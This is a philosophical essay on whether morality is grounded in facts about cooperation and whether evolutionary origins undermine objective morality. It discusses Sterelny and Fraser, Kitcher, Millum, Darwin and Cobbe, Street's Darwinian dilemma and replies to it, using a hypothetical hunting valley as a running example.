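Whether a norm helps people to cooperate is a matter of fact. The rule about the common pot left everyone with 20 units instead of 10, and it would have done so even if every player had thought it a bad rule. The same is true of norms for judging other people. If a neighbour refuses to help Piet after the deer hunt, the valley might think badly of anyone who refuses to help, or it might excuse people who refuse to help a deserter. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), a mathematical study of reputation, finds that stable cooperation depends strongly on which norm of judgment a society adopts. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) compares rival moral systems by how much cooperation each produces and how stable it is at different rates of error.

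Sterelny and Fraser define moral truth in terms of facts about cooperation. A set of norms is near-optimal if adopting it would help produce large, stable and "appropriately distributed" gains from cooperation. A moral truth is a maxim that belongs to a near-optimal set. On this view, "Keep your post" is true because hunters who live by it and by other good norms do better together than hunters who don't. There is probably no single best set, since what works depends on a group's size, its way of life and how much its members differ. A norm also doesn't correspond to a single fact about cooperation, because it affects many kinds of choice.

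They also claim that moral thinking evolved partly to track these facts. If different norms had made cooperation work, people would have tended to hold different moral beliefs. They suggest three ways this could happen. A child who shares her food sees that the other child is pleased, and is pleased herself, so norms of sharing come easily to her. Adults in a mixed society can see how people with other norms fare, for instance whether they help one another or carry on feuds. Groups whose norms keep the peace tend to outlast or absorb groups whose norms don't.

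Sterelny and Fraser's main example is the maxim against cruelty. They think it spread partly because it is true, and that its spread helps to explain why crowds no longer watch executions for entertainment. They conjecture that we would feel differently about cruelty if people could have cooperated only by widely supporting cruel punishment. They need something like this conjecture, since a belief that would have been the same whatever the facts were does not track them. But on their definition, support for cruel punishment would then have been right. They partly accept this. They say that a norm of taking pleasure in other people's pain could belong to a near-optimal set of norms if it got people to punish bullies and free riders.

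Sterelny and Fraser describe morality as a version of prudence, because most people do better most of the time by being moral. But people do not work this out each time. Sterelny and Fraser call our commitment to norms "ballistic", a word they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, meaning that once formed it continues without further steering. Someone who has made a promise does not decide, when the time comes to keep it, whether to feel bound by it, and may feel bound even when breaking it would benefit them. Selection could favour this kind of commitment because occasions when breaking a norm is beneficial are unusual, and because people prefer partners who do not recalculate whether to keep their commitments.

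### A good guide inside a bad theory

Most moral beliefs are mixed with false ones, for example about gods or purity. Sterelny and Fraser argue that this need not discredit the moral beliefs, which they compare with ancient Mediterranean astronomy. Around AD 200, people thought the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. Yet they could navigate by the stars, keep a calendar and predict higher tides at full moon. These practices worked because they responded to the sky. If the relation between day length and the seasons had been different, people would have noticed and planted their crops at other times.

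The details of belief in witches, by contrast, corresponded to nothing in the world. Burning witches did not stop crops from failing. Sterelny and Fraser doubt that it brought the survivors closer together, and if it did, accusing people of having tainted blood would have worked just as well.

Some cases lie in between. Certain Amazonian peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that eat other fish. The rule protects the women because toxins build up in such fish, but it would not help them avoid the same toxins in other foods. Ancient astronomy was more flexible than this rule, and Sterelny and Fraser think morality is too. A woman who believes that promises bind because a god is listening can still judge well whom to trust, what to forgive and when to confront a free rider, in situations her religion never mentions.

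Sterelny and Fraser call the vindication partial because tracking cooperation is only one function of moral thinking. Norms also show who belongs to a group and let people predict one another. Where custom forbids men and women to talk, a man who talks to women seems unreliable even if the custom is purely harmful. He also has to believe in the custom, because people judge each other's moral opinions as well as their conduct. Ancient sailors, by contrast, were under less pressure to share their neighbours' mistakes about Mars. Powerful people also bend norms to suit themselves, and Sterelny and Fraser suspect that small bands of foragers tracked the moral facts better than the first states did. So we should expect to keep some inherited norms and revise or drop others. How many belong in each group is unclear, since the three ways of tracking are plausible but nobody has measured how often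 they overcome the pressure to conform.

### Ethics as a technology

In his 2011 book *The Ethical Project*, Philip Kitcher also traces ethics to the problems of living together, but he denies that ethical beliefs track ethical facts. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) summarises the argument. Our ancestors could live in groups because they were capable of psychological altruism, which means adjusting one's own wishes and feelings to those one perceives in others. But their altruism was limited. They often ignored one another's wishes, which Kitcher calls altruism failure, and had to spend a lot of time making peace. Rules about sharing food and not starting fights reduced the trouble. Kitcher thinks people worked out such rules together in small bands, though for much of the story he claims only to show how it could have happened.

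Kitcher therefore thinks of ethics as a social technology. Engineers have improved transport by solving one problem after another, and they can tell a better road from a worse one without any idea of a perfect transport system. Ethical progress likewise means serving the functions of ethics better, beginning with repairing altruism failures. For example, under one ancient law, a man who killed another man's child was punished by the death of his own child. Kitcher counts punishing the killer instead as progress.

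This account explains ethical truth in terms of ethical progress. An ethical statement is true if the rule behind it entered ethical practice through a progressive change and would survive every further progressive change. Kitcher's best candidates for true statements are rough generalisations, such as that it is right to tell the truth.

Kitcher has historical reasons for putting progress first. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker in colonial America, drew up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman at his employer's request and felt uneasy afterwards. He discussed his doubts with other Quakers, became determined to oppose slavery, and travelled, preached and wrote against it for years. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, he saw a screen glow, and we can explain how the rays caused the glow. Kitcher finds nothing comparable in Woolman's case. Thousands of other people carried out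 similar transactions without discomfort, and nothing identified Woolman's unease as a *moral* feeling. Woolman reopened a conversation that eventually led people to accept that ignoring the wishes of slaves was an altruism failure. A defender of Sterelny and Fraser could reply that the conversation was itself the means of detection, since scientists also argue for years about what an instrument has shown.

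The two theories therefore mean different things by "objective". For Sterelny and Fraser, a maxim could be true even if nobody had ever accepted it. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher says that the problem ethics addresses is objective, because life in a tense and unreliable group would frustrate almost anybody, whatever they wanted. Which rules relieve the tension is also an objective matter. But the jobs of ethics can conflict, as when a society can develop its most talented members only by neglecting others, and then people have to decide together how much weight to give each job. Two traditions might make progress forever without agreeing, and there would be no ethical truth on the questions that divide them.

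Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that moral progress will last in the way this kind of objectivity requires. They also ask whether a true ethical statement would become false if human circumstances changed enough. Kitcher replies that the rule about honesty will last as long as people live together and need information from one another. Self-sufficient angels would not need this rule or any other part of ethics.

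### Feelings, rules and rulers

In *Morality's Dark Past* (2012), Sterelny had already criticized Kitcher's history of morality. On his reading, Kitcher makes human society depend on explicit commands, which people at first obeyed out of fear. Sterelny thinks cooperation came first, because commands need language, and language could have developed only among creatures who already cooperated a good deal. He attributes this early cooperation to sympathy, trust, better control of impulses and the pleasure of doing things together. For example, when he walks up a hill with his partner, he wants to go partly because she is going, not to obey a rule or do her a favour.

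In Sterelny's view, explicit norms became important later, perhaps when people began to specialise. A fisher, a hunter and a toolmaker who had to negotiate every exchange would quarrel constantly, so customary shares saved trouble. After the rise of farming, rulers took control of the norms. Early states spent heavily on religions that said their rulers had divine favour, and Sterelny doubts that so many rulers would have done this without benefiting from it. He also doubts that good arguments brought about the reforms Kitcher admires, since the end of slavery and votes for women both came at times of great economic and social change.

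Kitcher answers that he never meant to celebrate the whole history, and that his book describes how hierarchy distorted ethics. He thinks that feelings and rules strengthened each other, and that he and Sterelny mostly disagree about how much each contributed. This seems right about the early history. The later history is a bigger problem for Kitcher's view, because he judges ethics by how well it has done a particular job, and ethics has often done a different job for the past ten thousand years.

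It is less of a problem for the theory Sterelny later developed with Fraser. On that theory, a norm requiring peasants to revere their rulers can be false even if every peasant believes it, because its truth depends on what it would do for cooperation. Much of our tracking of moral facts also happens through feelings. Sterelny and Fraser think that efficient norms would usually forbid the conduct we find repugnant.

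### Equal, ranked and exploitative valleys

Three hypothetical valleys each have 100 people and the same total output. Anyone who works alone produces 5 units. The figures for the exploitative valley already account for the guards.

| Norms | Each of 90 people gets | Each of the other 10 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ranked | 8 | 28 | 1,000 |
| Exploitative | 11 | 1 | 1,000 |

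In both the equal valley and the ranked one, everyone does better than they would alone, so everyone has a reason to keep cooperating. Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, calls such a division a mutually advantageous combination. In one of his examples, A gets 3 and B gets 15 when both cooperate, and they get 1 and 10 when neither does. A gets 5 by cheating when B cooperates, and B gets 20 by cheating when A cooperates. If each would refuse to cooperate with the other again after being cheated, and there is an even chance after each meeting that they will meet again, A can expect 6 in total whether he cheats or not, and B can expect 30. If the chance is higher, both do better by cooperating. B gets five times as much as A, but this inequality does not make the arrangement less stable.

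Millum argues against philosophers who say we need moral facts to explain events. David Brink, for example, attributed unrest in apartheid South Africa to the injustice of the system. Millum thinks we can explain it without mentioning injustice. People resist rules that do not benefit them, and evolution has made us good at noticing such rules. So mutual advantage is the natural category that explains much of our moral judgement. But both egalitarian foragers and feudal lords can run mutually advantageous systems. Millum concludes that mutual advantage can't be the category of the morally good, because we can't use it to determine which of them is right.

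Millum considers two replies. Moral facts might be vague, as it is sometimes vague whether a person is healthy. Or societies might express the same value in different ways, as the ancient Greeks and the Callatians showed respect for their dead with different funerals. Millum answers that the range is too wide for either reply. People argue about where the right answer lies between full equality and feudalism, and rarely about whether it lies between them.

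Sterelny and Fraser, who published later, have a better reply because they require more than mutual advantage. A feudal system that wastes the abilities of most of its members falls well short of the best that cooperation could achieve. This standard rules out many unequal societies, but not the ranked valley, which produces as much as the equal one. Whether the ranked valley is ruled out then depends on what "appropriately distributed" means. If an appropriate distribution is one that keeps people cooperating, the ranked valley meets the standard. If it is a fair distribution in the ordinary sense, the theory assumes one of the moral ideas it was meant to explain. They seem to intend the first meaning, since they say that moral truths are stable because they are "fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive" to cooperate. In that case, no moral fact supports a poor man in the ranked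 valley who calls the division unjust, even though changing it would not reduce the valley's total output.

Kitcher proposes that everybody should have a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. He offers this as a suggestion for people to discuss, not as something that the history of ethics proves.

The exploitative valley is a harder test. Its ten victims would be better off alone, so only force keeps them working. Sterelny and Fraser can answer that force takes resources and provokes revolt, which is often true. But Sterelny's own account of history suggests that exploitation can last. Unequal societies built monuments such as Stonehenge before states with efficient means of coercion existed. He thinks that the poor may have had no better option or may have misjudged their interests, and that those at the top and in the middle may have made a deal that harmed the poor. If a theory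 requires only norms that suit "almost everyone", it gives little basis for defending a small enough minority.

Outsiders are in a worse position still, because Sterelny and Fraser measure cooperation within the group. If the valley lived by raiding people who could never hit back, its norms might serve its own members very well. *The promises and pitfalls of cooperation centred approaches to morality*, the abstract of a talk that groups their theory with Curry's, argues that such theories cannot explain some moral phenomena by cooperation. The wrongness of tormenting an animal seems to be one, since most animals will never be anyone's partner in cooperation.

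Kitcher can condemn the exploitative valley directly, because he counts ignoring the victims' wishes as an altruism failure. But he has to explain why repairing this failure is part of the function of ethics. He says people in the earliest bands needed each other so much that no solution could leave anyone out, but the valley does not need its victims' goodwill. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, accuses him of switching between two accounts of what ethics is for. If ethics exists to spare a group the harms of conflict, there is little for it to repair in the valley. If it exists to make people respond to each other's wishes whether or not this reduces conflict, Kitcher seems to have put a moral ideal into his description of its function.

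Kitcher denies this. He compares the conflicts to symptoms of an infection and limited altruism to its cause, and says the symptoms were so widespread that people had to treat the cause. He adds that altruism failures are now a global problem because people all over the world affect one another. This argument is strong for climate or war, where neglected people can cause trouble for everybody, but much weaker where the majority has protected itself from its victims and feels no symptoms.

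Kitcher also argues that anyone who wants to ignore a class of people needs a method of ethical discussion that supports ignoring them, and that such a method is hard to find. Slave-owning societies did find ways of deciding whose wishes counted, such as ancestry or scripture. Kitcher replies that a proper discussion would correct their factual errors and include the slaves. Probably no defence of slavery would survive such a discussion, but the decision to include the slaves is a moral one, and facts about stable groups do not settle it.

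### Whether useful norms bind anyone

Suppose that fog hides the lower end of the valley. Piet can catch the hare, tell Lena that the deer broke through somewhere else, and never be questioned. Sterelny and Fraser can still say that his leaving is wrong, because "Keep your post" belongs to a good set of norms whether or not obeying it is beneficial on a given day. Their account of commitment also explains why many people in his position would stay. But if Piet feels no such commitment, the theory gives him no further reason to stay. Sterelny and Fraser acknowledge that the power of moral facts to move us comes from typical human psychology, not from the facts themselves. "Objective moral authority, if it is anything, is ballistic commitment", they write.

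Kitcher discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who approves of honesty as a general rule but cheats when it is safe. If the knave objects to a particular norm, Kitcher invites him to join the conversation. If he rejects ethics altogether, Kitcher asks what he would put in its place, since the known alternative is the anxious life of our ape-like ancestors. This is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish ethics, but not to Piet, who wants everyone else to stay ethical while he eats the hare. He could not defend this to Lena in an open discussion, but he does not have to defend it in the fog.

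The blog post *Morality and evolution 2* (2014), which discusses a draft of Sterelny and Fraser's paper, makes a more general objection. It grants that cooperative societies build better infrastructure and that their members live better. But it argues that these are instrumental facts, which tell people how to get something they want without showing that anyone ought to want it. It adds that survival is not good by definition, and that dying with dignity may sometimes be better.

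Like a tax law, the norm applies to Piet even if he wants only the hare, because the facts in question are not about what he wants. The objection has more force against the standard itself. We can grant that a set of norms makes cooperation stable and profitable, and still ask why that should decide what is right.

Sterelny and Fraser can reply that if facts about cooperation explain why we have moral concepts and what we apply them to, there may be no further fact to look for, just as there is no further question whether a liquid known to be H2O is really water. This reply needs a close fit between moral judgments and facts about cooperation. In the exploitative valley the fit is poor, and many people are surer that exploiting the ten is wrong than they are of any theory of morality. Kitcher avoids the difficulty by denying that anyone has to derive ethics from plain facts. On his view,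 people always start with some ethical commitments and revise them as they learn more. That is a sensible description of moral reasoning, but it implies that facts about cooperation can improve a morality that already includes concern for other people and cannot create that concern in somebody who lacks it.

### What determinism leaves untouched

Determinism does not affect these comparisons between sets of norms. Even if the past and the laws of nature settled long ago that a valley would adopt the rule about ceremonial hats, its people would still have been better off without it, just as Lena would still have died without the doctor. Determinism does not rule out progress as Kitcher understands it, either. Abolishing slavery repaired an enormous altruism failure, even if Woolman could not have acted otherwise.

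The claim that Piet failed in his duty is less secure. If Haji is right that obligation requires alternatives that determinism removes, "Keep your post" can be an excellent norm for hunters even though Piet had no obligation to keep his that day.

Sterelny and Fraser's theory gives compatibilists a way to answer Haji. Norms help people cooperate by influencing what they do. Demanding that a man with a broken leg stay at his post achieves nothing, whereas demanding it of a greedy man may well keep him there. A good set of norms would therefore excuse the injured man but not the greedy one, and the weak sense of "can" distinguishes them in the same way. If people instead excused everyone who could not have acted otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature, under determinism they would have to excuse every deserter, and joint hunts would soon end. An incompatibilist can reply that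 this shows only that it is useful to *say* that Piet failed in his duty. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether moral truth is anything more than membership of a near-optimal set of norms, which the two sides dispute.

Basic desert, however, cannot be identified with facts about cooperation. People who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer may punish free riders more reliably, so the belief might belong to a near-optimal set and count as true on Sterelny and Fraser's definition. But it would be true because of the good that the norm does, and basic desert is by definition independent of any such good. A free will sceptic could therefore accept their theory and still deny that Piet deserves to suffer in the basic sense.

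## Whether evolutionary origins undermine objective morality

If moral facts are facts about cooperation, as Sterelny and Fraser think, natural selection may have helped people notice them. Other philosophers think evolution would have given people confident moral beliefs whether or not any of those beliefs were true.

### Darwin's bees and Cobbe's protest

Darwin warned in *The Descent of Man* that a social animal with human intelligence need not have a human conscience. If people were reared exactly like hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These people would still have a conscience in Darwin's sense, so a woman who had spared her brother on a fond impulse might feel that evening much as Piet felt about the hare.

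Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer and social reformer, persuaded Darwin to read Kant. In a letter from the Darwin Correspondence Project, he contrasted Kant, who looked only into his own mind, with himself, "a degraded wretch looking from the outside thro' apes & savages". When he sent her an early copy of his book, she was appalled. In 1883 she recalled telling him that his doctrine would "sound the knell of the virtue of mankind" if people generally accepted it, and she still thought so.

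In her 1871 article "Darwinism in Morals", Cobbe accepted that duties vary with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food, she argued, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, but the principle of benevolence would be the same. She did not think changed circumstances could justify the conscience Darwin imagined in people raised like hive bees, because no form of benevolence tells a woman to murder her brother. She compared conscience to a compass needle that may swing but points to one true pole, and objected that Darwin's theory left no such pole.

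Darwin answered in his second edition that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of their community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had suggested that a superior bee would look for a milder way of limiting the population, but Darwin doubted this because many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls.

Cobbe's protest conflates two worries. One is that people would have had different moral *beliefs* if they had evolved differently, and the other is that different things would have *been* right and wrong. The first does not imply the second. A species that evolved under permanent cloud would have no beliefs about the stars, but the stars would still exist. Darwin made the two worries hard to separate by saying that for the bee one course "would have been right and the other wrong", although his theory supported only the claim that she would feel bound by a rule.

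Cobbe was more alarmed by the idea that moral truth might have differed, but the difference in belief is just as much a problem for her view. If the moral law is the same for everyone, the bee-women are wrong even though they follow their consciences, and they could not discover this from their feelings. We likewise cannot tell from ours that we were luckier. Cobbe replied that no people had ever turned useful killing into a moral duty. Yet in an 1874 essay she repeated a report from Fiji of a young man taking his cheerful mother to be strangled. He explained that her sons ought to put her to death now that she had lived long enough. If the report is accurate, human consciences can vary more than Cobbe had allowed.

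### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) builds an argument on the worry about belief. It argues against realism, the view that some claims about value, moral or otherwise, are stance-independent.

Street begins with the beliefs, held nearly everywhere, that people have reason to do what helps them survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return good treatment. We can easily imagine creatures with the opposite beliefs, but if they acted on them they would endanger themselves, attack their young and leave few descendants. She thinks selection shaped basic tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than moral opinions themselves, and that these tendencies strongly influence what we believe when we reflect. If we had evolved like lions, for example, mothers might not resent a male for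 killing their young. She calls the biology speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, sets out the moral version of her argument in steps that run roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on our moral beliefs.
2. There are stance-independent moral facts.
3. Either that influence had some relation to the moral facts or it had none.
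4. If it had none, it only distorted our beliefs, and they are unjustified.
5. If it had some relation, it avoided distorting our beliefs only if it made them track the moral facts.
6. It did not make them track the moral facts.
7. So our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and rejects the second step. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, points out that, strictly, the argument forces us to give up either stance-independent moral truth or our claim to know any.

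Street supports the fourth step by comparing natural selection to wind and tides. Someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat might arrive, but only by astonishing luck.

To support the sixth step, she compares two explanations of why parents believe they should care for their children. One is that the belief is true, and that ancestors who could recognise such truths did better. The other is that ancestors who held the belief looked after their children, and so left more descendants. She thinks the second explanation is simpler, because it does not need moral truths. She also thinks it is clearer, because an animal that fails to notice a fire may burn, but it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth would harm it. Finally, she thinks it explains more. People tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment, and it is easy to see how this belief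 could have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Someone who thinks the belief is false cannot explain it by saying that people recognised its truth.

### Whether something else links survival and moral truth

Some realists agree that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true, but deny that any match with the truth must be luck. A barometer can predict a storm without being affected by it, because low pressure affects the barometer and also brings the storm. These realists look for a third factor that similarly links survival and moral truth.

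According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Robert Nozick was the first to suggest a link between evolved moral beliefs and objective moral truths, in 1981. He thought that the features that make helping one's children ethical also make it increase fitness. David Enoch proposes that survival is good, so beliefs that helped our ancestors survive tended to favour something good. Erik Wielenberg proposes that the mental capacities that give people rights also lead them to believe they have rights.

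Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that animals that enjoyed nourishing food and disliked injuries left more offspring, and that we have come to value what we enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the one who feels it and pain usually bad, selection pushed our beliefs about value towards the truth, because it made certain things good by making them pleasant and also made us think them good. If either assumption is false, many or most of our beliefs about value are probably false. But everyone would have to admit that, realist or not, so Skarsaune thinks it is no special problem for realists.

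This helps with only some of Lena's complaints. Skarsaune's premise implies that hunger is bad for her children, but not that it gives Piet a reason to stay at his post. Skarsaune answers that evolved tendencies unrelated to pleasure and pain have a weaker hold on us. Christians reject returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected admiration for altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject treating outsiders worse. These examples show that people can resist such tendencies, but not that the beliefs they keep about promises and duties are true.

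Street also objects that such replies assume the moral views in question and then observe that evolution led us to them. A bee-woman could equally assume that the good of the hive matters most, note that killing brothers serves it, and conclude that selection led her kind to the truth. She and we would reject each other's premises.

Defenders reply that we cannot show that our senses are reliable without using them either. Street thinks the cases differ. Arguing that my eyesight must be good because I can see a table and evolution gave me eyes is useless, but we can explain why evolution favored reliable senses, since animals that failed to detect solid objects would have run into them or been eaten. *Applications in Metaethics* argues that this explanation is also circular. If we are reading a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and halfway through we read that experts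 destroyed every unreliable book of its kind, we have no new reason to believe the book.

That seems a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but perceptual and moral beliefs still differ in another way. Creatures that evolved very differently from us, such as the bee-women, would probably agree with us about where the table is, but on Darwin's assumptions they would have very different beliefs about how to treat brothers.

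### Whether the badness of pain depends on us

Street argues that pain is not bad independently of our attitudes, whether or not a sensation must be disliked to count as pain. If a sensation can be a pain without being disliked, a drug might make a patient with a broken leg enjoy the pain, and it seems implausible that the pain would still give him a reason to get rid of it. If a sensation counts as a pain only if the creature dislikes it, then its badness depends at least partly on that dislike, which is an evaluative attitude.

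Skarsaune replies that few realists ever claimed this much independence. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, two of the best-known realists, allowed that pain is bad partly because of how we respond to it, but they denied that its badness depends on our beliefs or judgements about it.

This seems the better way to draw the distinction in Lena's case. Her children's hunger is bad for them partly because they mind it, but it would be no less bad if everyone in the valley, including the children, believed that hunger does not matter. Street can still ask how we know that suffering is bad regardless of what anyone believes, but this claim requires much less independence from human feelings than the one she attacks.

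### Whether selection could have tracked moral truth

Artiga thinks realists have given up too early on the idea that our moral beliefs evolved to track moral facts. He thinks Street's case against it is weak, but he does not claim that the idea is true.

The argument assumes for the sake of discussion that moral facts exist, so an explanation that mentions them is no less simple for doing so. If her point is that moral facts are themselves an extravagance, that was already an objection to realism, regardless of evolution. Likewise, an argument against angels does not improve if we add that our beliefs about angels probably do not track any. The doubt about whether moral facts can affect anything is also an objection that evolution does not strengthen.

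Artiga's main argument is that explaining moral beliefs by their truth is compatible with explaining them by their usefulness. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that detect moving air, and they run away when the air moves as it does near a predator. This system evolved because the signal was often correct and because running away saved the insect, and neither would have been enough alone. Moral beliefs could likewise have helped our ancestors both because they were often true and because they led to useful behaviour.

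The example shows that the two explanations can go together, but the moral case lacks a similar connection between the fact and the benefit. Running away helped the cockroach because there really was a predator. Caring for children increases the number of descendants whether or not it is a duty, and it is hard to see what the duty would add.

A moral naturalist, who identifies moral facts with ordinary natural ones, can explain this more easily. If "Keep your post" is true because keeping it makes cooperation beneficial, then that benefit also explains why people who followed the norm did well.

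Street anticipated this reply. She grants that selection could have made us good at noticing these natural facts. But we also have to know that they are the moral facts, and she asks what makes them so. The answer might depend on our attitudes. Suppose that Ann's good is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If her attitudes changed so that, even fully informed, she would not want herself to want a long life, then a long life would no longer be part of her good. Street does not object to this view, since it makes value depend on attitudes. Another naturalist might say that a long life is part of Ann's good even if she could never come to care about it. To discover facts like that, naturalists tell us to start from our firmest moral judgements, such as that Hitler was depraved, and work out what they have in common. But selection influenced those judgements too,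 and Street thinks that an ability to discover what goodness consists in would have helped our ancestors even less than an ability to see that a particular act was good.

If killing their brothers is part of the best way for bee-women to live together, then a theory like Sterelny and Fraser's seems to imply that it is right for them. Their moral beliefs would be as well founded as ours, and neither group would have needed luck to reach the truth. But moral truth would then have been different if we had evolved differently, which is what Cobbe feared. The naturalist can avoid that result by being a realist who insists that the killing would have been wrong anyway, but then has to explain how we, and not the bee-women, came to believe the truth.

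### Whether reasoning can correct evolved bias

The obvious explanation is that people reach moral beliefs by thinking. William FitzPatrick, who challenged the biology behind Foot's ethics, argues that evolution gave us general intelligence, which people then developed through culture and training. Natural selection did not favour a talent for quantum physics or higher mathematics, and no one explains a physicist's beliefs just by what helped her ancestors reproduce. FitzPatrick thinks moral reflection may be similarly autonomous, so people may believe slavery is wrong because they have understood why it is wrong.

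Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed our values, but denies that it gives us an independent check on them, because we can test evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements. If nearly all of them are mistaken, testing them this way is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. She also doubts that an ability to grasp moral truth could have arisen as a mere by-product of other abilities. Such an ability would presumably be complex and specialised, like the human eye, which nobody thinks emerged by accident while selection was favouring something else.

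The comparison with the eye may be unfair. If people discover moral truths by the same general reasoning they use elsewhere, there is no special moral faculty to explain. *Applications in Metaethics* recommends treating different moral beliefs differently, since selection might have pushed us away from the truth about incest, which many people think wrong in itself, and towards the truth about pain. Our ability to judge what makes an act right or wrong might be a by-product of a general ability to work out what depends on what.

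Clear reasoning can correct some biases, such as a raider's indifference to hungry children in the next valley. But that correction relies on the judgement that hunger matters, which did not come from reasoning. A bee-woman who reasoned equally well from her own starting points might only become more consistent about killing her brothers. FitzPatrick's reply works best against the claim that evolution explains all our moral beliefs, since no one has shown that it does. The reply does not yet explain how reasoning lets us discover stance-independent moral truths, although mathematicians may face a similar question about numbers.

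### What remains if the argument succeeds

Richard Joyce accepts more of the sceptical conclusion than Street does. He asks us to imagine a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you learned that someone had slipped you this pill, you should stop relying on the belief until you found other evidence for it, even though it may well be true. Joyce thinks that an evolutionary explanation of moral judgement has much the same effect. He is mainly concerned with why people think of acts as forbidden or required at all, rather than why they condemn one act and not another. His argument therefore threatens Lena's belief that Piet had an obligation, not just her view of what it was.

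By itself, the evolutionary argument shows only that moral beliefs lack justification. Joyce has other grounds for his error theory, the view that moral judgements are meant to state facts but are never true. He thinks that to call an act wrong is to say that people have a reason not to do it whatever they want, and that there are no such reasons. He suggests that people might still keep moral language as a useful fiction, because it can strengthen their resolve. A determinist could accept all this, but Joyce's case does not depend on determinism.

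Street keeps the justification and gives up stance-independence. On the constructivist view she sketches, a judgement about what Piet has reason to do is true if it would survive once he had tested his evaluative attitudes against one another and against the facts. Piet can therefore be mistaken. At noon he thought the hare worth leaving for, but he also cares about Lena and her children, and on reflection he would probably conclude that he had more reason to stay. Evolution does not threaten this kind of truth, since it helped to supply the attitudes the truth depends on. Street thinks nothing was valuable before there was life, and that creatures began to value things because those who valued certain things tended to survive.

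The drawback of Street's constructivism is clear if Piet is consistently selfish. Philosophers often discuss an imaginary version of the emperor Caligula who loves torturing people and whose values are consistent. Street's view implies that he has conclusive reason to torture. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, she devoted an article to arguing that this is less counterintuitive than it seems. The handout also raises a problem about judging other people. Evolution may have left Piet fairly reliable about his own reasons, since they depend on his own attitudes. But Lena's judgement about Piet's reasons is true only if it fits *his* attitudes, and nothing in her evolutionary history guarantees that. She could find out what he cares about and work out his reasons from there, but she would have to know that constructivism is true, and Street's challenge to realists seems to apply to that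 belief too.

Korsgaard, whose constructivism follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value her own capacity to choose, and must therefore value it in others. If she is right, Caligula and the bee-women are mistaken by their own standards. Critics mostly attack the step from oneself to others, because a person can think her own capacity to choose is important to her without thinking everyone's is important.

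### The argument that objective morality needs God

Cobbe believed that conscience copies a fixed law expressing God's will. Some Christian philosophers now argue that without God there would be no objective morality, or at least no knowledge of it. Mark Linville argues that if there is no God, selection would have given us our moral beliefs whether or not they were true, whereas a believer can suppose that God meant people to recognise moral truths. William Lane Craig says that without God human morality would be just a by-product of social evolution, with no claim to be objectively true. In a 2011 debate with Sam Harris, who rejects free will, Craig also argued that if all our acts are determined, nobody has moral duties, because "ought" implies "can".

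The argument from determinism is narrower than Craig wants, because it bears on obligation but not on whether it was bad for Lena's children to go hungry. Compatibilists deny that it succeeds even against obligation. Determinism does not make moral beliefs unreliable, since Lena's belief that the deer escaped would also have been determined, and it is reliable because the deer's escape caused it. Belief in God does not settle whether determinism is compatible with responsibility. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards was a determinist who thought that people are fully answerable to God.

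Linville's argument about knowledge is harder to answer. Artiga acknowledges that our moral beliefs could track the truth if a benevolent God had given us only true ones. But people have sincerely defended duelling, slavery and contempt for outsiders, and this is easier to explain by natural selection and local custom than by a God who wanted us to know better. A believer can reply that sin has corrupted our judgement, but she has the same tools as anyone else for telling sound judgements from corrupted ones. She also relies on a moral judgement when she says that God is good and that goodness means love. Evolution could have shaped that judgement too, since theologians among the bee-women would presumably believe that God was pleased when they killed their brothers.

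It is also unclear whether God would make morality objective in the main sense. If acts are wrong because God forbids them, moral truth depends on God's stance. Craig answers that God's commands express his loving nature, and that this nature is itself the standard of goodness. A critic can ask why a loving nature is good and a cruel one is not. Craig will reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Wielenberg, who does not believe in God, agrees, but he thinks explanations can stop at basic moral truths, such as that tormenting someone for fun is wrong.

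### Lenman on doing without an independent moral reality

Craig and Wielenberg both want moral truth to rest on something independent of human concerns. Lenman, who criticised Foot's comparison of people with plants, thinks morality does not need this. In his view, people engaged in moral inquiry want to live in a community and are trying to work out norms they can justify to one another. They can do this well or badly, but they are not trying to describe a separate moral reality.

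The valley example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose Lena learned that the true moral law, independent of what anyone needs or cares about, commanded hunters to abandon their partners for hares. It is hard to see why she should obey. She wanted a promise she could rely on and food for her children, and the discovery would make neither less important to her. Street's argument has little force here because, on this view, people work out norms together and don't claim to detect anything that evolution might have hidden from them.

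The view works less well against people who do not want to justify themselves to everyone. The majority in the exploitative valley might be content to justify their norms to one another and ignore their ten victims. Lenman can condemn the majority, and so can anyone who wants a community that includes the victims, but he cannot say that the majority has overlooked a moral fact that already existed.

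Lenman can also answer Cobbe up to a point. He is an expressivist, meaning that he thinks moral judgements express attitudes, and we can have attitudes towards imaginary situations as well as real ones. When we say that killing a brother would be wrong even if we had all evolved to approve of it, we express our opposition to killing him in that situation too. On this view, our approval would not make the killing right. But the bee-women could say just as sincerely that sparing him would be wrong even if they had evolved to love him, and no independent fact would settle the disagreement.
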